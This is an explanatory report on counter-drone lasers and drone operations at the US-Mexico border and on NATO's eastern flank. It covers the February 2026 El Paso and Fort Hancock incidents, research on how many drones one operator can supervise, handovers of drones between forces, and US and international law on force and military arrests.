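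The laser's automatic shut-off worked during a test at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 March, when an airliner bound for Albuquerque entered the same one-degree angle as the simulated threat the laser was tracking, according to DroneXL (2026). The laser was not firing, and its beam could not have reached the airliner. At ten kilometres, one degree covers a width of about 175 metres, so an aircraft far behind the target can easily be in line with it. The laser also shuts off if its pre-fire checklist is incomplete, according to AeroVironment, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run* (2026).

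No public account describes software that decides whether a drone is hostile. JTF-SB's deputy commander told Vincent that his people use powerful cameras for some of the identification. This suggests that people judge what the cameras show, although the task force has not published how a crew approves a shot.

In the public record, both incidents are attributed to a lack of notice between agencies, and neither is attributed to software. In El Paso, the FAA closed the airspace because CBP and the Pentagon had not coordinated the laser's use with it. At Fort Hancock, CBP had not told the task force about its drone flight, so the troops did not know the drone was CBP's.

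It is less clear whether a person or a program mistook the balloon for a drone. Metal-coated film reflects radar well, so a sensor may have contributed, but nobody has published which sensor the crew relied on or what it showed. In June a congressman was still seeking a report on what had caused the El Paso closure (Lopez (2026), in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*). Until an investigation is public, software remains a possible contributor to the identification errors.

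The automatic shut-off would not have saved the CBP drone, because it protects other aircraft near the line of fire and the drone was the target.

### How much notice is worth

The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose a counter-drone crew sees 400 drone tracks a month, and 5 per cent of them, or 20, belong to the other force. The crew leaves every announced drone alone but misjudges and shoots at 10 per cent of the unannounced friendly drones.

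If the other force announces half of its flights, ten friendly drones arrive unannounced each month, and the crew shoots at one of them. If it announces 95 per cent, one arrives unannounced each month, and the crew shoots at a friendly drone about once every ten months. The table also shows what happens if the crew or its software gets better at telling friendly drones from hostile ones.

| Friendly flights announced | 10% of unannounced ones misjudged | 5% misjudged | 1% misjudged |
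|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One shot at each month | One in 2 months | One in 10 months |
| 95% | One in 10 months | One in 20 months | One in 100 months |

If only half the flights are announced, the crew would need to cut its error rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent to achieve the same effect as announcing 95 per cent of flights. That would be hard for people looking at a small object in the dark, or for software trained on pictures of similar commercial drones. A shared flight schedule is probably cheaper and can start sooner.

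The schedule helps only if it reaches the crew. Suppose the crew shoots at 1 per cent of announced drones because headquarters did not pass on the schedule. With 95 per cent of flights announced, that would add 0.19 mistaken shots a month to the previous 0.1, for a total of roughly one every three and a half months. Most of the remaining risk would then come from announced flights.

The number of mistaken shots also depends on the number of drones. The example's 400 tracks are close to JTF-SB's recent monthly count, but officials told Congress that more than 27,000 drones were detected within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or about 4,500 a month. If 5 per cent of those were friendly, as in the example, the first case would produce about 11 mistaken shots a month instead of one.

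Short-notice flights are the hardest to announce. CBP's proposed docking stations would launch a drone within five minutes of an alert, and a phone call through two headquarters could take longer. Launching the drone would therefore have to automatically trigger a message that marks it as friendly on the laser crew's display. The crew would also need to be able to trust the mark, because a smuggler who copied it could fly a drone across the border safely.

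### The March test and the April agreement

The first corrective step was a test at White Sands on 7 and 8 March, held by the Pentagon's counter-drone office, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), and the FAA. About half a dozen other agencies took part. The two February incidents had sped up the test, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026). The military said the test would "specifically address FAA safety concerns" (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*).

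AeroVironment, which makes the laser, says it hit both stationary and flying targets and that the controlled scenarios showed no harm to civilian aircraft. This account is not independent, but the FAA was present and was evidently satisfied. On 10 April the FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement, which DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year* (2026) describes as declaring the system safe for use in national airspace.

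The agreement addresses both issues behind the El Paso closure, which were whether the laser endangers other aircraft and how the Pentagon works with the FAA. Public descriptions of the test and the agreement do not cover how CBP tells JTF-SB about its flights, nor do they list DHS as a signatory.

The Pentagon has also deployed more than $20 million worth of equipment on the border in four months, including seven fixed and mobile systems for disrupting or disabling drones, according to the Department of War. It also widened the military's power to protect the national defense areas along the border. The 13 sensors that feed the shared network could help troops recognise a CBP drone, provided the network shows who owns it. More crews need that information now that the military has these weapons and wider powers.

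DefenseScoop dates the Fort Hancock shoot-down to 25 February. The next day, a JIATF 401 official said that the agencies already had the relationships and procedures to coordinate quickly. In a joint statement, the agencies promised more cooperation and communication. Neither the official nor the joint statement described a specific change, and no published rule appears to require CBP to send its flight plans to JTF-SB.

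### Shoot-downs since August

JTF-SB began using the laser on the border on 24 August. It announced that it had shot down three drones on the nights of 25 and 26 August. The announcement gave no location, but *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) places the shots in the Rio Grande Valley in southern Texas. By 4 September the total had reached 11, according to Northern Command figures in OKDiario's *11 drones de los cárteles derribados en la frontera con México*.

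The task force called the first three drones hostile because they directly supported activities that posed a physical threat to troops and border agents. An unarmed drone with a camera can meet that standard. The task force's commander told Vincent that 95 to 98 per cent of the drone activity it observes is reconnaissance for human trafficking, and that it has seen no lethal drones along the US side of the border. CBP also flies small camera drones in the same area, so a crew may not be able to tell the two apart by how they look or fly.

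American officials reportedly gave Mexico more notice than CBP had given JTF-SB in February. They coordinated each of the nearly 100 shoot-downs in August with Mexican military and border authorities beforehand, according to a Fox News correspondent cited in Infobae's *Frontera México-EEUU* (2026). Neither country has published the procedure, but calling before every shot would take too long against a small drone, so they may have agreed on areas and times.

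The official totals are hard to reconcile. Northern Command counted more than 300 drones disabled by all methods in 2026 up to 4 September, while Eurasia Review's *U.S. Builds Momentum Shooting Down Drones Along Southern Border* (2026) puts the total at about 400 through August. JTF-SB reported detecting 378 drones between 22 August and 22 September, of which only 15 led to engagements and 75 to turn-backs. If the 11 laser shoot-downs in that period all count as engagements, other weapons account for only four, although Northern Command reported more than 100 drones disabled in August alone. Most of those may have come before 22 August, or the task force may count a jammed drone that flies home as a turn-back.

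The laser's effect on smugglers is also uncertain. The military claimed a 75 per cent fall in drone activity, according to AVweb's *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (2026). About two weeks later, the task force's deputy commander told reporters that detections and engagements were rising noticeably. Both statements could be true if the fall was limited to the area around the laser. These figures all come from the forces that fire the weapons, and none shows how many of the 378 drones were friendly or how often a crew was wrong. Section 130i requires the Pentagon to publish reports on whether it destroyed drones "properly or improperly", and these should include mistakes like the one at Fort Hancock.

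More laser crews are likely to join the border mission. On 2 September the Army gave AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract for dozens of 30-kilowatt lasers, and a separate trial of lasers and microwave weapons covers five bases, including Fort Bliss (NTN24's *Adiós, narcos* (2026)). No public report through October 2026 appears to describe another friendly drone shot down on the border, or another airport closed because of a laser. A lost drone would be easier to hide than a closed airport, and the agencies' statement on Fort Hancock did not say whose drone it was.

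## How many machines one operator can supervise, and what a handover costs

In both Texas incidents, a crew was dealing with one object at a time. Armies and border agencies now want one person to supervise many machines at once, and every call to the other force takes time that the operator could have spent on another machine. Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of machines one person can handle, and it is easy to add the time spent on those calls.

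### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They imagined a robot that drives in whatever direction its user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Its neglect time is how long the user can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the user needs to get it working properly again.

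Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone has a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds. Once the operator has instructed one drone, it needs no attention for 60 seconds, which is long enough to instruct four others. The operator can therefore handle five drones.

Olsen and Goodrich point out that neglect time is shorter on crowded ground, where a robot needs help sooner, and with users who don't trust the robot and step in before it needs them. Slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but the robot may also get less done. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in the tests with simulated robots in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight.

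### Waiting for the other force

Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the formula in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). A drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Cummings and Mitchell did not consider time spent waiting for another force's consent, but the formula can include it if the operator has to stay on the radio until the answer comes. If every action requires a 15-second wait for consent, the example becomes 60 ÷ 30 + 1, and the operator can handle three drones instead of five.

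| Average wait for consent per action | Drones one operator can handle | Neglect time needed to handle five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 4 | 80 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3 | 120 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 2 | 240 seconds |

The average wait is also 5 seconds if only one action in three needs consent that takes 15 seconds. Two forces that agree in advance on routine movements and call each other only about the rest would therefore get back one of the two lost drones.

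The consent call cuts the number of drones by 40%, from five to three, and cuts useful work by half, assuming a drone does useful work only during its neglect time. Without the call, each of the five drones works for 60 seconds in every 75, which equals four drones working without a break. With the call, each of the three drones works for 60 seconds in every 90, which equals two.

If the operator can send a text request and turn to another drone while waiting, most of this loss disappears. Each drone then takes only 15 seconds of the operator's time in a 90-second cycle, so one person could handle six drones and get as much work from them as from the original five. But the operator has to come back to each drone and remember what it was waiting for, which Cummings and Mitchell call cognitive reorientation. They could not measure this separately, so an operator can't count on handling all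 six.

The formula also leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With that limit, the operator in the example could handle three drones without consent calls and two with them. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) also found that busier operators left vehicles waiting longer, so delays can lead to further delays.

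### From four simulated drones to a hundred robots

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them serving or training as officers. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission, in two 30-minute sessions, with one of four levels of computer support. Adding the time drones were observed waiting for the operator cut the formula's estimate of fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, by 36 to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting came from problems the operators had not noticed.

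The smallest cut, 36 per cent, was at the highest level of automation, where the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Some trouble therefore still went unnoticed with a human on the loop.

At another level, the software predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them, often by delaying a strike. The operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. This over-reliance differs from the more familiar kind, in which people accept a wrong answer. Operators also had to ask permission to delay a strike, which the simulation granted or refused after five seconds. This was about as close as the experiment came to simulating another authority's consent. The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from them.

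Programmes for larger swarms avoided the formula's limit by letting one command direct many machines. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on one such system, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots at once. If a 15-second command directs ten drones, each drone takes 1.5 seconds of the operator's time, and the formula gives 41 drones. This works only while the ten drones can do the same job without individual attention.

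DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this outdoors in its OFFSET programme. The final exercise was in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base. One team brought up to 139 drones, 44 ground robots and 100 virtual vehicles, and one "swarm commander" in a virtual reality headset directed them all. The commander picked a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software chose the vehicles for it. Oregon State University compares this to a quarterback selecting a play.

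Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and found overload in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates. But the headset had no eye tracker, so they took visual workload from a model built for a different task. The 3.2 per cent figure is therefore uncertain, because a swarm commander's work is mostly visual.

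The commander also had a lot of help from other team members, who changed batteries and watched for safety problems, and from the experimenter, who relayed messages that needed the commander's answer. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system. Printed codes stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs, so nobody had to work out whether a person was a fighter or a civilian. The exercise showed that one trained person can direct a hundred robots, but judging what that many robots have found is harder.

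### Awareness in the 2026 trials

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well pilots kept track of their drones. Six experienced pilots wore headsets showing a miniature three-dimensional city, where 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspected buildings by themselves. The pilots stepped in when a drone lost its position signal or came too close to something. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked what the drones were doing.

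| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload reported by pilots (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The total work more than doubled between 5 and 15 drones, but the pilots' knowledge of the drones got much worse. A force that measured only the ground its drones covered would conclude that 15 was the best number. One pilot said he would be comfortable with 5 in the real world and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

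With larger fleets, the pilots stopped checking individual drones and mostly reacted to alerts. That is a sensible way to cope, but it makes them depend on the software to detect trouble. The trial did not test what happens when an alert fails to appear. It was also small, so the slight difference between 10 and 15 drones may be due to chance.

A handover changes the number of drones an operator has to watch. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect people in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to rate the effort at least as high as for a swarm that had stayed at the smaller size, although several described a decrease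 as a relief. When the swarm grew by eight, their accuracy fell, and some described large increases as stressful or disorienting.

This suggests that a force should hand over drones a few at a time and not expect the operator who gives them up to recover fully right away. It is weak evidence for anything more specific, because the viewers were online volunteers who watched clips and did not control any drones.

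None of these experiments had operators under two separate commands sharing authority over the same machines. OFFSET came nearest in its final days, when two teams flew their swarms at the same time. But the organisers gave each team half of the town, so neither needed the other's consent or had to hand anything over.

### Handing a drone from one force to another

Suppose a CBP operator is using a drone to follow two walkers and wants to hand the drone over to an army operator because the walkers are about to enter ground that only the army can watch. A careful handover has five steps.

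1. The CBP operator gives notice: which drone, where it is, how much battery it has, what it is following and when the army should take over. The notice can go to an officer who has just gone off shift, or arrive too late for the army operator to prepare. It can also leave out the most important fact, such as that one of the walkers is a child.

2. The army operator accepts, and names the moment of transfer. Silence must not count as acceptance. If it does, CBP may stop watching a drone that the army operator hasn't noticed. An acceptance can also come from someone with no authority to give it, or from a software agent that accepts every request in the right format.

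3. CBP's control station releases the radio link and the army's takes it. For a few seconds both stations may be able to send commands, or neither. A drone that loses its link often flies back to a stored home point, which at this stage is still the CBP post.

4. The army operator checks the settings before giving any commands. These include the home point, the permitted area, the alert threshold and whether the drone is flying itself. If the army lacks the right to set parameters, it can check them but still has to call CBP to change one. The operator should also confirm that nearby counter-drone crews know who now controls the drone.

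5. Both forces log the time, the names, the software version and the settings. If they keep separate logs with clocks a minute apart, the record may show two controllers for that minute, or none. After an accident, each force could then truthfully claim that its own log puts the other in charge.

Xu and colleagues describe two common failures when people take over from automation. Either the operator has not been following events and cannot act in time, or the machine is in a different mode than the operator thinks and behaves unexpectedly. A handover between forces makes both more likely, because the new operator usually has not seen the earlier part of the flight and may have trained on different software.

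A handover also takes the operator's attention away from the other drones. If the five steps take 90 seconds, an army operator who already has five drones on the 75-second cycle misses six interactions of 15 seconds each. A second person could do the handover while the operator keeps flying, but then the operator has to take over from that person. Early versions of FleetScape sped up the switch to a single drone by automatically centring and enlarging the view, but pilots complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission.

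The Navy and Coast Guard arrangement described earlier avoids part of the handover, because the same crew keeps sailing the ship when tactical control changes hands. A border drone could work the same way, with the CBP operator keeping the controls while the army officer directs the flight. The link would not have to be transferred, but the consent calls would still be necessary.

### A million drones and the people who decide

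NATO's Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) would raise these problems on a much larger scale. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes a network of drones and sensors along 3,500 kilometres of frontier with Russia and Belarus. The first phase covers eight countries from Finland to Bulgaria, according to myportal.gr's Greek summary of a Defense News report, *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*. NATO aims to have an initial ability to counter drones in 2027, according to Adamowski (2026), *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*.

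Software would fly the drones, while humans would decide on strikes. Major Ben Schiff, a US Army officer who manages the network's shared data system, told reporters that people need not fly them because "we don't have a million pilots". He wants to automate the most boring part, when drones circle looking for targets, according to 24 Chasa's *Новият отбранителен план на НАТО*, a Bulgarian account of Politico's reporting. The million is presumably a figure of speech, since the plans mention thousands.

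Automating the flying lengthens neglect time and so raises fan-out, but people still have to make the strike decisions, and the number of those depends on the enemy. Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 hostile drones cross a sector within ten minutes and 20 people are on duty to approve interceptions. Each person has 25 decisions to make, with 24 seconds for each. If understanding an alert takes 20 seconds, as in the earlier counter-drone example, four seconds remain for judgment. If each decision also needs 15 seconds for another force's consent, it takes at least 35 seconds, and the 20 people can deal with at most about 340 of the drones in the ten minutes.

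At that pace, most approvals would amount to accepting the software's identification. A commander could instead approve a whole group at once, such as everything that crosses a certain line in the next ten minutes. A human would still make the decision, but before seeing most of the targets, and the approval would also cover a border guard's drone that strayed into the group. As reported, Schiff's principle allows either arrangement. The protection it offers depends on how many people are on duty and how many targets each approval covers.

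The principle still has some value. On a quiet night with three alerts, an operator has time to look at each one properly, call a neighbour and say no. Antena 3's *NATO ridică o nouă „Cortină de Fier”, cu inteligență artificială*, a Romanian account of reporting by Bild and Business Insider, quotes a US Army spokesman who says the network should give commanders more time. Earlier detection could do that, provided the forces don't use the extra time to handle more targets with the same staff.

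Antena 3 also reports that if one node of the network fails, the others immediately take over its functions, so the handover happens without anyone being notified or accepting it. This causes little trouble if the node only relays radar tracks. But if the node's role also includes authority to approve strikes, and the node that takes over belongs to another country or ministry, the governments need to settle beforehand whether that authority moves with the data.

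### Where border guards would connect

In Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, the border guards answer to interior ministries, while EFDI is a military project. TechRadar describes connections between drones, satellites and the information systems of NATO members, but does not mention border guards. The guards would most likely connect through the national nodes that, according to myportal.gr, engineers from 12 allied countries are learning to build. Each government could then decide whether its border guards' towers and drones send data to the node, and what the guards see in return.

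The technical work may be quick. Myportal.gr reports that in a test in Romania, five specialists connected three different sensors to the country's air control and reporting centre in about four days. It will probably take longer to agree on which border guard data soldiers may hold and who responds to the node's consent requests.

Border guards also need to appear on the network for their own safety. Ruitenberg (2026), in *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’*, quotes a Latvian commander on the contested ground between the armies in Ukraine: "Any movement is destroyed." In peacetime, much of the movement near a NATO border is the border guards' own. If a crisis turned that area into a zone where machines look for targets, army operators would need to have every border guard patrol and drone on their screens before the first alert.

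## Which rules on force apply, and who answers for harm

An army uses drones to look for targets at the front, and a border guard can use the same model to look for people to stop. The law on shooting differs between the two jobs. A crew that moves from one to the other and keeps the same drone settings could therefore kill someone unlawfully while following its usual procedure.

### Conduct and status

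In law enforcement, an officer's right to use lethal force depends on what the other person is doing. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow officers to shoot in response to an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and in a few related cases, such as arresting someone who poses that danger and resists. Officers must first consider lesser means, and may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. US constitutional law is similar: in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no serious threat.

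In armed conflict, whether force is allowed depends more on the target's status. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are asleep or retreating, and don't have to try to capture them first. They may not attack fighters who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Even against a lawful target, attackers must take precautions, and must hold back if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

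Suppose an armed drone is watching a man with a rifle on a smuggling trail at night. The nearest patrol is two kilometres away.

| Situation | What the drone's crew may do |
|---|---|
| Peacetime, rifle on his back | Follow him and guide a patrol to him, but not fire |
| Peacetime, he aims at an agent within range | Fire, if nothing less would stop him in time |
| Armed conflict, he is a smuggler who takes no part in the fighting | The same as in peacetime |
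| Armed conflict, he is an enemy fighter | Fire without warning, if the expected civilian harm is not excessive |
| Armed conflict, he is an enemy fighter with his hands raised | Not fire |

Criminals do not become fighters just because a war has started. A peacetime smuggler, a wartime smuggler and an enemy fighter would look much the same on the drone's camera, and a rifle does not show whom a man fights for, if anyone. The crew needs information from outside the image to tell them apart.

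Wartime rules apply to violence between a state and an armed group only if the group is organised and the fighting is intense enough to count as an armed conflict. A government cannot bring those rules into force just by declaring a war. The United States has been accused of ignoring this limit at sea. The Coast Guard and other law enforcement agencies used to lead efforts to stop drug boats, but since September 2025 the military has been destroying suspected ones from the air, as Bloomberg's *Why Trump’s Boat Strikes Put US in Murky Legal Waters* (2025) describes. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels and is acting in self-defence.

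Most published legal opinion rejects that claim. An analysis in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that human rights law governs the strikes, and that the people aboard would not have been lawful targets even under the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* treats drug interdiction at sea as peacetime law enforcement, in which non-lethal force has worked well. In *Attacking Drug Boats*, Corn and Watkin (2025) call both of the administration's arguments "inherently defective". WOLA, a Washington advocacy group on Latin America, calls the strikes extrajudicial killings. On the public facts, the critics have the stronger case because carrying drugs is a crime, not an armed attack.

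No public order appears to apply wartime rules to people on the land border. If one did, the drone's crew might have orders to shoot the man on the trail, even though he would be doing the same thing he did the night before.

### How a rule becomes a machine setting

Lawyers write rules on force in terms such as "imminent threat". Software can use only what it can measure or what someone enters, so people have to translate the rules into settings. The table shows roughly how an armed drone's settings might differ.

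| Setting | Law enforcement | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon lock | A person unlocks the weapon for one threat | A commander may unlock it for an area and a period |
| What the software looks for | Behaviour, such as aiming at someone | Signs of enemy forces, such as uniforms and military vehicles |
| Warning | By loudspeaker, if there is time | Not needed before attacking fighters |
| When to stop | The threat has ended | The target has surrendered or is wounded, or civilians have come too close |

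Behaviour is harder to detect. To determine whether the man is aiming at an agent, the software needs the agent's position, which may be on the other force's network.

Detection settings that work in one situation may also fail in the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model flags 90 per cent of the people who carry rifles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who don't. Near a front line, where 500 of 1,000 people carry rifles, it flags 450 of them and 25 unarmed people, so about 95 per cent of its alerts are right. On a quiet border, where only 10 of 1,000 carry rifles, it flags 9 of them and about 50 unarmed people, so about 15 per cent of its alerts are right. A crew that learned to trust the model at the front would be wrong to trust the same model at the border.

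When the situation changes, someone has to decide which rules now apply, and someone has to update the machines' settings. US forces have two sets of standing rules, one for combat and one for most work inside the country, including support to civilian authorities. The president or the defence secretary can move troops from one to the other. That order goes down the military chain of command, so it does not reach Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which follows its own department's use-of-force policy. If a CBP technician controls the settings of a drone on loan to the army, the soldiers could receive new rules while the drone kept the old ones.

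The two forces could store each set of rules as a named profile, show the active profile on every operator's screen, and require a duty officer from each force to confirm a change. The wartime profile could expire after, say, 24 hours unless someone renews it. If communications failed during an invasion, however, drones could lock their weapons when soldiers needed them. That risk may be acceptable on a border where nearly everyone is a civilian, but probably not where soldiers are fighting from trenches.

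### Soldiers and police work in the United States

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The Act now covers the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, but not the Coast Guard or National Guard troops under a governor's command.

A second law, section 275 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, requires the defence secretary to issue rules that bar troops who help the police from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests, unless another law allows it. According to a House of Representatives report quoted in Just Security, the exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act are generally restricted to civil disorder, disasters and threats to federal property.

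Courts have developed three tests for a violation of the Posse Comitatus Act, according to Mirasola (2026), in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*. The tests are whether the military regulated, forbade or compelled someone's conduct, whether troops took a direct and active part in law enforcement, and, most broadly, whether military activity pervaded the work of civilian officials. Government lawyers have traditionally applied all three. In the Justice Department's *Military Support for Customs and Border Protection Along the Southern Border* (2021), they approved limited military help with CBP's inspection and observation work.

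An Army drone that follows a person on foot and sends the position to CBP probably passes the first two tests. If its operator uses a loudspeaker to order the person to stop, the military is compelling conduct. The broadest test is harder to apply. If alerts from Army sensors triggered most of CBP's drone launches, and an Army forecast determined where its patrols went, the military could direct much of the agency's work on a given night without a soldier meeting anyone. No court appears to have applied the test to automated alerts.

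The Act punishes whoever "willfully uses" the troops, meaning whoever in the chain of command made the decision, and not the troops themselves. But prosecutors almost never use the Act. The Justice Department's lawyers know of only two prosecutions, both of Army officers in 1879, and both probably ended in acquittal. The Act restrains the military mainly because government lawyers advise their departments to obey it.

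### The national defense areas

Soldiers may detain trespassers on a military base, and since April 2025 the government has used that power at the border by making land there part of military bases. The first of these national defense areas covers 109,651 acres in New Mexico and counts for three years as an extension of Fort Huachuca, an Army base in Arizona, according to Military Times' *Military takeover of New Mexico borderlands challenged in court* (2026). There are now six such areas in four states.

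The government relies on two legal grounds. One is the traditional power of a base commander to keep order, which courts treat as a military purpose outside the Posse Comitatus Act. The other is section 2672 of title 10, passed in 2015, under which the defence secretary may designate soldiers to enforce federal law and make arrests to protect military property. The secretary must first find that the soldiers need this power, could not do their duties as effectively without it, and have access to proper training. Soldiers may not hold the people they arrest in a military jail, so they must hand them over to civilian authorities.

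These powers concern arrest and do not loosen the rules on lethal force. Trespassing on a base does not make a person a fighter, so soldiers there may still shoot only in response to an imminent threat.

An August 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Whether the Posse Comitatus Act Prohibits Military Personnel from Making Arrests Outside*, concludes that soldiers may also follow trespassers out of an area and arrest them in its "immediate vicinity". The office, which interprets the law for the executive branch, argued that such an arrest still protects military property, and that trespassers would otherwise learn to avoid arrest by running across the boundary. The opinion is advisory and sets no precedent, according to CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing*.

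Mirasola, a law professor who used to advise the Defense Department, objects that section 2672 mentions work outside military property only for civilian staff. An exception to the Posse Comitatus Act must be express, so the section cannot authorise soldiers to do this work without mentioning them. He also argues that the three court cases the office relies on differ from this situation. Two began with investigations of service members, and the third was a theft inquiry by a largely civilian agency working with the FBI.

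The Office of Legal Counsel concedes that section 2672 could be read Mirasola's way and that no court has interpreted it. It also assumes, without deciding, that the government created the areas lawfully and that soldiers would have enough evidence for an arrest. Mirasola's reading is more convincing. The argument from the base commander's traditional power is stronger, at least when a soldier chases someone a few metres past the boundary, but it weakens as the chase goes farther.

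That distance has to be given to a drone as a number. A person walking at five kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in ten minutes, and a drone can easily follow that far. The office expressed no view on arrests far from the original trespass, and no public document gives a limit in metres or minutes. Whoever sets the drone's pursuit limit will therefore be interpreting the opinion, and may not have read it.

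The boundary is also uncertain. One designated strip is 60 feet wide, according to The Independent, so a person could cross it in about 13 seconds. A county sheriff who shares one of the areas with the military said her office had received no specific information about the boundaries and had only the signs to go by, according to ProPublica's *Why We Went Looking for National Defense Areas*. The ACLU of New Mexico, a civil liberties group, says the government has not given the public accurate maps. If the map in a drone's software were wrong by 20 metres, the software could place a person inside a 60-foot strip he had never entered.

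### What the courts have ruled

Most of the court rulings on National Defense Areas concern whether a trespasser has to know that the land is military. Prosecutors use two old trespass laws and won their first two convictions in New Mexico soon after the government created the area there, according to *U.S. Attorney Ryan Ellison Announces First National Defense Area Convictions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico). Prosecutors won few of the later cases in the state.

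An investigation by The Texas Tribune (2026) and ProPublica found that by March 2026 prosecutors had charged at least 4,700 people with military trespass, and that about 60 per cent of the cases had ended with the charge dropped or dismissed. At least nine judges in New Mexico and West Texas had found the prosecutions legally deficient, many because no evidence showed that the defendants knew they were on military land. The government had put up signs, but in 1,300 New Mexico records that gave a distance, most of the migrants had not come within 1,000 feet of one. Chief Magistrate Judge Gregory Wormuth wrote that posted signs alone did not show that a defendant could have seen them. When judges threw out charges, prosecutors refiled more than 1,600 of them with a different charging document.

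Some Texas cases did end in convictions. In June 2025, Judge David Briones in El Paso convicted an Ecuadorian man of illegal entry and of entering military property, and sentenced him to time served plus one business day, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Many other defendants in Texas pleaded guilty because they would have had to wait in jail for a trial.

The Tenth Circuit has ruled twice in one case without deciding whether the trespass laws require knowledge. Border Patrol agents found Komiljon Toirov, an Uzbek citizen, hiding in brush in the New Mexico area in May 2025. A district judge held that the laws do require knowledge and upheld his release before trial. In August the Tenth Circuit cancelled that order because the judge had treated the question of knowledge as enough to decide whether to release him. The judge ordered his release again, and the government appealed. In December,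 in *United States v. Toirov* (2025), the Tenth Circuit upheld the new order because the government had shown almost nothing else to suggest that he would flee. That decision is not binding precedent. The government gave notice of another appeal, but no later appellate ruling appears to be public.

Better sensors would solve only part of the prosecutors' problem. At one trial, they could not show where the defendant, Jose Omar Flores-Penaloza, had crossed the border, and Wormuth acquitted him of trespass after 40 days in custody. A recorded track from a tower or drone could have shown his route, but it would not have shown whether he knew he was trespassing. If the New Mexico judges are right, a soldier who arrests someone because of a drone's track may lack sufficient grounds for a trespass charge. A recorded loudspeaker warning in a language the person understands would be better evidence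 of that knowledge.

These rulings do not settle whether the areas are lawful. In October 2026, three nonprofit groups sued, arguing that no statute allows the government to create the areas. One of the groups searches the desert for missing migrants and says the closures keep its volunteers out. If the groups win, soldiers in the New Mexico area could lose their power to arrest people there, and every boundary in the drones' software would have to change.

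So far, soldiers have not used the power often. JTF-SB counted 68 apprehensions by its troops up to March 2026. Mirasola writes that the military has arrested hundreds of people in these areas, but he may be including later arrests or arrests by the Border Patrol.

### When border guards become combatants

In a war between states, a government can make a paramilitary or armed law enforcement agency, such as its border guards, part of its armed forces. Article 43(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the government to notify the other parties to the conflict when it does this. The guards then have the rights of combatants. They may take part in the fighting, and if captured they are prisoners of war, not criminals. But the enemy may also attack them at any time, as it may attack soldiers.

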